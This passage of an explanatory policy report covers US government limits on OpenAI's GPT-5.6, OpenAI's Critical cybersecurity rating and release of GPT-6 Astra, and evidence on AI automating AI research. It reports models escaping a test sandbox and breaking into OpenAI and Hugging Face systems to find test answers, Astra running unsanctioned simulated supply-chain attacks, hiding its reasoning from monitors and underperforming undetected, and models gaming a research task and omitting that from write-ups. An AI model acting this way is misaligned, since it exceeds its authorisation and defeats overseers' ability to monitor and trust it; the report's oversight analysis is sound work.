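OpenAI soon had its own model to release, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, wanted the company to offer it first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Sam Altman announced the preview with the words "Bad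 news" and said the company had planned to give everyone access. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

In a licensing system, a developer needs permission to release a model and faces a penalty for releasing it without permission. Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that both elements were now in place, because officials decided who could use GPT-5.6 and when everyone else would get it, and the controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat to any company that refused. The Center leans left, but people on the right said much the same. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the executive order an involuntary licensing regime in practice. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*,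 treated GPT-5.6 as the answer to whether the government had singled out Anthropic.

OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it would have found that hard to do. Altman's announcement makes clear that the company would have preferred a full launch, and it had just watched a competitor lose its two best models in an evening. Still, OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation, as Fortune (2026) noted. It called the preview a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process, and it may also have thought the government's goodwill was worth a delay of about two weeks.

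The critics are therefore right about the effect, though "licensing" is in one way too generous a word, because applicants for an ordinary licence can read the requirements and can usually appeal if they meet them and are still refused. The Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew the requirements for a model like GPT-5.6. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could share covered models with foreign governments.

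Secrecy also makes abuse hard to detect. Conner imagined an administration that gave its own party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refused the other party, or that delayed one company's model while approving a competitor's. He had no evidence that either had happened. He wanted Congress to give the executive temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. Members have since introduced several bills on frontier AI.

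The arrangement could also affect what companies tell the government. OpenAI showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do before launch, and in response the government asked it to limit the release. After the order against Anthropic, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that such treatment could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models.

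### The request to pause cryptography research

The disputes over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were about release. In early December, news organisations reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on breaking encryption, the mathematics that protects online banking and private messages. A pause would have affected the companies' internal work on models that no customer could use.

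VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer that they were making faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and it was unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. This would strongly support the licensing argument, but VandeHei named neither the models nor the sources.

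The NSA disputed the reports of a pause request on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The accounts may be partly compatible, because VandeHei attributed the request to the Trump administration, not specifically to the NSA.

The government had already confirmed that there was cause for concern. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some encryption in current use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). It urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the mixed messages confused even security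 experts and that the price of bitcoin plunged.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried to reassure people in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies planned to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule. This plan is better evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously than the warning alone.

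They did not mention a request to pause or announce a pause. They defended the research, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. But they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they were adding safeguards to keep both commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks.

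The companies also withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, after consulting the government on what to disclose and when. This is sensible if the details would help an attacker. But the joint statement contained no hashes, although in April Anthropic had published hashes of its unreleased findings about software flaws so that people could later confirm what it had known.

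## GPT-6 Astra: from a critical cybersecurity rating to release in four weeks

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but it slowed its next model, Astra, under its own safety framework. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that Astra might have reached the framework's highest level for cybersecurity, Critical. It released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement and two days after confirming the rating.

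### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and applied the April 2025 version to Astra. That version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

A model at the High level makes an existing route to such harm significantly easier, while a Critical one opens a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that now limit the number of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

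- with suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help;
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI put no number on "many" and did not say how strong a system's defences must be for it to count as well protected.

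High models need security controls during development, but the strongest protections against misuse can wait until outsiders get access. A Critical model could do severe harm while it is still on the company's own servers. Someone could steal it, or an employee could misuse it. The model could also attack other systems without anyone intending it to, and the framework lists OpenAI's own infrastructure as a possible target. The framework therefore requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard in April 2025. It had no Critical models then, and said it expected to update the framework before it had one.

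The Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards before the chief executive or a delegate decides on a release. The group can ask for deeper tests or propose stricter conditions, though under the framework it should keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

Since OpenAI restructured in 2025, the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these decisions, has belonged to the nonprofit that controls the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, says the committee can halt a release and has a duty only to OpenAI's mission. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that it had twice formally requested a delay and met no pushback. But its members are part-time directors, and the group found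 no public evidence that the committee has its own staff.

### The Hugging Face incident

While OpenAI was developing Astra, some of its models, but not Astra, escaped from a test. In July 2026 the company was giving several models a very difficult set of hacking tasks, with reduced safeguards. Copies of the models, working as agents on separate tasks, found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet, though OpenAI had meant to prevent both. Some then broke into OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, largely to find answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release.

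OpenAI missed several chances to stop the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand how serious the problem was. They had some weaknesses fixed, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July. Not For Private Gain points out that the company later admitted that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

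OpenAI concluded from tests after the incident that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. This supports the framework's premise that some models need strong protection before release. But the framework requires the strictest protection only for Critical models, and OpenAI had not rated the research model Critical.

Some critics thought the model should have been rated Critical. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models*, quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, who said it "looks awfully like" the model met the Critical criteria. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog Midas Project, also thought the models met the criteria on a plain reading, but he conceded that the phrase "of all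 severity levels" left room for dispute because the flaws the agents exploited might not have included the most severe kind.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating. On 1 September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently never gave the research model that designation. If the critics were right, OpenAI had been developing a Critical model for weeks without applying its rules for such models.

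### The incident and the rating as reasons to slow down

OpenAI decided on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, and announced this the next day. It tightened its security rules and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, but let other work on the model continue.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused parts of development over safety concerns.

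It is easy to credit the pause to the Critical rating, since the framework calls for a halt at that level. But OpenAI later wrote that it paused training after the Hugging Face incident in order to strengthen its training systems. On 18 August it had told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The two statements are compatible if the incident prompted the pause and the rating added to the safeguards, but they leave some doubt about how much each contributed. The measures divide roughly as follows:

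| Measure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Immediate stop to research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Incident |
| Quarantine of the research model | Incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Incident |
| Pause in Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | Rating |
| Monitoring of all Astra's work with tools, beyond training and tests | Rating |
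| Limits on advanced cybersecurity work at release | Rating |
| Longer hold on the largest training run | Both |

The Critical rating therefore explains less of the slowdown in training than the August announcements might suggest. It clearly affected how OpenAI handled Astra and what customers could do with it. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so it is unknown how long the rating delayed the launch.

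Anthropic used the news to contrast itself with OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. That was a convenient claim for a company whose own models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The absence of a pause does not show whether a company has better safeguards or is less willing to stop.

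On 28 August, OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra. On 1 September, it confirmed Astra's Critical cybersecurity rating and said it planned to release the model soon. The general release followed on 3 September.

### When a false alarm is worth the cost

OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. A company that follows such a rule-out standard will sometimes add protections that a model turns out not to need. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how burdensome a false alarm is, how much harm the protections would prevent, and how likely the model is to be dangerous.

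Suppose, using invented numbers, that a delay and extra safeguards cost $300 million, whether or not the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, releasing it without them carries a 2% chance of a $200 billion disaster, an expected loss of $4 billion. The safeguards would prevent three quarters of that loss, or $3 billion.

Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold when tests cannot rule it out. The precaution pays for itself if *p* × $3 billion is more than $300 million, so *p* must be above 10%. If *p* were 20%, four out of five alarms would be false, but the precaution would still prevent an average of $600 million in losses for every $300 million it cost.

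The calculation is very different for a company that counts only its own losses. Suppose OpenAI would bear a tenth of the damage and other people the rest. Even if the company knew for certain that the model was dangerous, the safeguards would save it at most $300 million, so it would gain nothing by paying for them. This is a good reason to have a written rule before a dangerous model arrives, and to doubt that a company will always follow it voluntarily.

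False alarms also do harm that is hard to measure. If a developer says of every new model that it cannot rule out the highest level of danger, people will eventually stop paying attention. Astra's rating did not have this problem, because OpenAI later judged that the first alarm was correct.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI relied on automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from known flaws. The score may exaggerate Astra's ability, because details of the flaws could have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore made a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, a part of the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship model, while generating far less text. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody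 had reported before.

These results came from the version of Astra for approved cybersecurity users, not the one ordinary customers get. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it could not solve every hacking problem. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that it scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, the test at the centre of the Hugging Face incident.

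In the expert assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI did not state which condition for Critical the model had met, but its summary closely follows the first condition, which covers finding and exploiting flaws in many systems. Two systems are a small sample for a claim about "many", and OpenAI did not show that the flaws covered all levels of severity. The rating is plausible, but it depends on OpenAI's judgement about how far the results generalise.

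Stronger outside evidence came on 1 December, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The paper describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its design had passed a security review, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both broke in. The successor did so in all 12 attempts, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the test measured the models' ability rather than what a customer could do with them.

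Zero Energy resembles the second condition for a Critical rating, a complete attack on a well-protected target. Its results support OpenAI's decision to apply that rating, but they came three months after customers got the model.

### The evidence for releasing it

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against the model acting without authorisation. For misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can rephrase a request and try again, so OpenAI also needed filters and account monitoring to catch requests the model did not refuse.

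OpenAI also restricted what most people could do with the model. The standard version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, code that demonstrates an attack on a flaw, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Defenders also use such code, but OpenAI initially allowed only a small group of testers to do advanced cybersecurity work. It planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

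OpenAI tested whether Astra would act without authorisation by using honeypots, which are forbidden targets that a model might attack when it is stuck on a task. It built them around the hardest ExploitGym problems, in a simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to access the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a separate simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

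The British institute got a less reassuring result when it tested Astra before release in simulated cybersecurity evaluations with the filters off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. According to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026), Astra ran supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software that the target relies on, in 29.2% of simulations. It created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects, but touched no real systems.

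OpenAI found that Astra was much better than Sol at staying within its authorised task, while the institute found that it was worse. Both findings can be correct because the tests used different situations. OpenAI modelled its honeypots on a failure it had just spent weeks studying. A score of zero suggests that OpenAI had fixed that failure, but the British institute's results show that the improvement did not carry over to every similar situation.

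The institute published these results on 28 September, 25 days after the release. But OpenAI did have outside evidence at launch. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by the institute and by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

Monitoring was supposed to catch misbehaviour that training had not removed. In OpenAI's system, simple detectors check every token a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff receive a top-priority alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also monitored customers' use of Astra with tools.

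But Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that the model had more control over its written reasoning, the text that monitors read, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without detection. It could sometimes evade the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage.

OpenAI stressed that it had mostly seen this when it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra generally broke fewer security rules than Sol. Still, monitoring had become less reliable for the model where OpenAI needed it most. Future capability tests are also harder to trust if a model can hide that it is underperforming, because a low score might understate its abilities.

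### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The framework affected OpenAI's behaviour. After the warning of 7 August, the company stopped some internal work, bought more monitoring and restricted functions that customers would have paid for. It also announced an unfavourable finding within a day, before the finding was certain. OpenAI would have been unlikely to do these things if the framework were only for show.

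The critics' best argument is about how OpenAI decided that Astra was safe enough to release. The company had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but it confirmed Astra's rating without doing so. Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI was therefore improvising safeguards "at the moment of need". On 18 August, OpenAI had acknowledged that it needed an approach beyond the existing framework, which it promised to revise. The critics gave it some credit for this but objected that a safety policy should not have to wait for a serious incident.

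The order of events also helped OpenAI avoid a formal halt under its rule for models rated Critical. By the time it gave Astra that rating, it had built new safeguards, restarted its large training run and decided that the model was fit for release. The public timeline fits two interpretations. OpenAI may have done the required work early, as a rule-out standard is meant to encourage, or it may have postponed the rating until it would have no further effect.

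A written standard would have helped to settle the matter. If OpenAI had said in 2025 that a Critical model must refuse 99% of harmful cyber requests, or must be unable to evade its monitors, anyone could have compared Astra with that requirement. Instead, the company judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it published no number to define that phrase. OpenAI followed its framework in recognising the danger and responding to it, but it decided for itself that Astra could leave the highest level, using a test it had not set in advance.

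Critics had already accused OpenAI in February of not applying the required protections against misaligned behaviour to GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High cybersecurity rating. According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods. The framework is ambiguous on this point because it mentions such autonomy in describing the risk but not in stating the requirement. Johnson argued that OpenAI could not use this excuse for the Hugging Face models, which had worked by themselves for days.

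It is also unclear how much anyone inside the company resisted the release. OpenAI did not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee in its announcements of 1 and 3 September. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and moved the work into existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the people leading the work all reported to its head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

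Outsiders have little power to enforce OpenAI's promise to stop developing a Critical model. Not For Private Gain notes that in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate, narrower policy to comply with California and EU rules. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking that policy, but the policy does not include the promise to stop.

### The second pause and safety cases

Seventeen days after Astra's release, OpenAI stopped work again. It reported in November that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The stricter controls introduced in August had not prevented another containment failure. The pause did not involve a new capability rating.

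OpenAI then moved frontier training and testing into environments with no live internet connection. It had its strongest models attack the barriers, and the models found ways out of isolated machines and new routes to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October. By November, OpenAI could also stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

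During the second pause, on 28 September, OpenAI proposed a different way to decide whether training should continue. It wanted developers to work towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Other safety-critical industries already use them, but OpenAI called them an aspiration because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

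A capability threshold requires extra protection once a developer thinks a model may be dangerous. A safety case would require the developer to explain why each frontier run is safe enough, whatever the model's rating. A safety case would have been useful before the Hugging Face incident, when the model that caused it had no Critical rating and OpenAI did not fully understand what the model was doing.

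The proposed procedure gives more people the power to say no. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes these steps:

1. The training team explains how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses, and the team must respond.
3. Senior leaders in research and safety, and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
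4. Training pauses automatically if staff do not respond to a priority alert in time.

The team must also have a plan to stop every affected run if someone finds a problem that undermines the argument. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group could only make recommendations, so an individual veto is a real change. The board's Safety and Security Committee would also have access to the safety case.

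OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. They would give auditors enough access to check whether a safety case is valid, but the power to stop a run would remain with OpenAI's own leaders. OpenAI has also called for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

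## Claims that AI is automating AI research

The safety cases that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 would apply to a model before it had any customers. By then, AI companies were already using their models internally at that stage. Automated AI research means using AI systems to build better AI systems. If it went far enough, it would become recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they have not reached that point, but each published figures in 2026 on how far the automation had progressed. Most of those figures come from data that only the company holds.

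### Anthropic's figures on code and productivity

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* came out on 4 June 2026, three days after the company announced its first paperwork for a share sale. Anthropic reported that as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. That figure had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

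The 80% figure counts lines of code that went into production. It doesn't show who decided what the code should do or who checked it. The eightfold figure also counts lines, regardless of their value, and Anthropic conceded that it was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

In a simple model, an engineer spends half the day on code and half on meetings, design and review, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work. Even if coding became instant, the engineer could only double the amount of code. Commenters made this point in response to METR researcher Thomas Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's figure. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers now write code they would once have skipped, for instance to try out more ideas. That is useful, but if good ideas are no more frequent than before, most of the extra code won't contribute to progress.

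Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. This comes closer to what people want to know, but respondents had to imagine doing their jobs without tools they use all day. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, and cited METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

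Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to disclose the wording of its staff survey question and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had already concluded that an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, its framing and other problems.

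The most convincing numbers in the June report come from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and must make it run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic trains models 52 times faster. But every model was given the same task, so the results do show that the models improved at it.

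Anthropic found much less evidence that Claude could choose what to work on. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged the suggestions and preferred Mythos Preview's to the researcher's 64% of the time. In a footnote, Anthropic reported that when it ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models had become good at spotting some human mistakes, but their judgement was still far from being better than the researchers'.

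### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September, three days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction". Some of these tasks would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

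Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had chosen the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and graded itself. The definition also sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much direction the human may give, so a system that finished a few such tasks with frequent help could arguably qualify.

The figure that drew most attention was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. It compares how long coding agents ran for OpenAI's research organisation in mid-August with how long its people worked, both counted in eight-hour days. Until June, the agents had run for less time than the people worked. The figure does not mean that agents did three quarters of the research, because running time measures effort, and an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends them finding a better training method. OpenAI's human total also includes managers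 and people who build infrastructure, because it counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher.

OpenAI's spending figures have the same weakness. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that it also had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents may not explain the whole increase.

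The company also reported that over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These tasks are shorter than the few-day tasks in the definition of an intern, and harder tasks needed more help.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using a taxonomy from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Very little of the output was high-level planning. Volume is a poor measure of importance, since a major decision can take only a sentence to write, but OpenAI confirmed that people still set priorities and chose which results to pursue.

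OpenAI's claim is believable mainly because it is modest. The milestone was also a roadmap goal, so meeting it did not oblige the company to do anything. OpenAI's safety framework has separate thresholds for AI self-improvement. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold. OpenAI did not explain in its September post how the new intern compared with that threshold.

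### How much a partial speed-up is worth

A large multiple on part of a job gives a smaller one on the whole. If AI accelerates a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI makes 80% of a researcher's work ten times faster. A job that used to take 100 hours now takes 28, with 20 hours for the part AI doesn't help with and 8 for the rest. The whole job is about 3.6 times faster.

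| Share of work accelerated | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Once AI is fast at most of the work, making it faster hardly helps, and the pace depends on how much work remains for people. Anthropic's engineers were already producing so much code that human review had become a bottleneck.

AI progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' work, so making researchers 3.6 times faster does not make progress 3.6 times faster. The best outside estimate of Anthropic's progress is therefore more striking than it first appears.

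METR, which had staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026, concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but readers cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

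Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from the estimate to what it implies about researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The reasoning is easiest to follow with round numbers:

1. Suppose that more computing power and better methods normally contribute one unit of progress each per year, two in total.
2. Doubling progress makes four units. If computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast.
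3. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate with the same computing power takes 3 × 3 = 9 times as much labour.

Cotra estimated that the necessary boost to labour was 4 to 9 times when the acceleration began, allowing for uncertainty, and perhaps 10 times by November, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. This is consistent with the boost of about 12 times that Anthropic staff had informally reported from the company's internal models. But the staff estimate has the same problems as the March poll, and Cotra's calculation depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold boost would also require AI to accelerate at least 90% of the researchers' work, even if it did that share instantly. That is hard to reconcile with how much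 steering OpenAI's agents needed, though Anthropic's agents may need less.

Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the automated-research threshold in its RSP, but Cotra concluded that it had already crossed it. In a public document in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version of that document to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. Anthropic's public statement was accurate on that indicator, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how close the company was to a factor of 2.

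### What outside tests found

METR also independently measures what models can do. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Anthropic, the time horizon had been doubling roughly every four months. Claude Sonnet 3.7's was about an hour and a half in March 2025, and METR found that Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR then added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

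Sixteen hours is two working days, so OpenAI's claim about tasks of "a few days" is plausible, at least where a computer can check the result and failing half the time is acceptable. The models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

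A small METR experiment avoided the guesswork of staff surveys by randomly assigning people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. It also covered only one task, again with an easily measured goal.

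Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training technique as good as SDPO, a recent human discovery they had never seen. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used in AI training, and no internet access. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol achieved 15% of the gain from SDPO after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5's technique did not help.

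Both models inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, and their records show that they recognised the effect this would have. Fable 5's notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up omitted them. A researcher would therefore have to check everything such a model reported, which would reduce the time saved.

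Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, also failed to match it fully. Owen and Bye inferred that coming up with an idea and carrying it out are both still bottlenecks. But they tested only one technique, and another might have been easier to rediscover.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents even more freedom. They asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 to write a paper on the central question of each of two unpublished papers, and gave it six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agent's versions as they would conference submissions.

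The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas similar to the human authors', then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up on their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Automated reviewers warned them about many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

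Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the scores were so low that this bias probably didn't change the outcome.

All these results fit the view that models are now very good at reaching a goal somebody else has defined, but they conflict on research judgement. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos Preview often suggested a better next step than the researcher had taken, while the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested chose badly and METR's staff found no use for the tests that models designed. The results differ partly because Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the researcher's choice could be improved. The tasks also differed, since choosing the next step on a given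 problem is easier than deciding what would count as a good answer or recognising that the whole approach is wrong.

There is less conflict than there may seem between METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled and Owen and Bye's conclusion that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", because a tool can greatly speed up people who know what they want without being able to replace them. According to Bot Mutiny, METR itself found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic had seen "signs of life".

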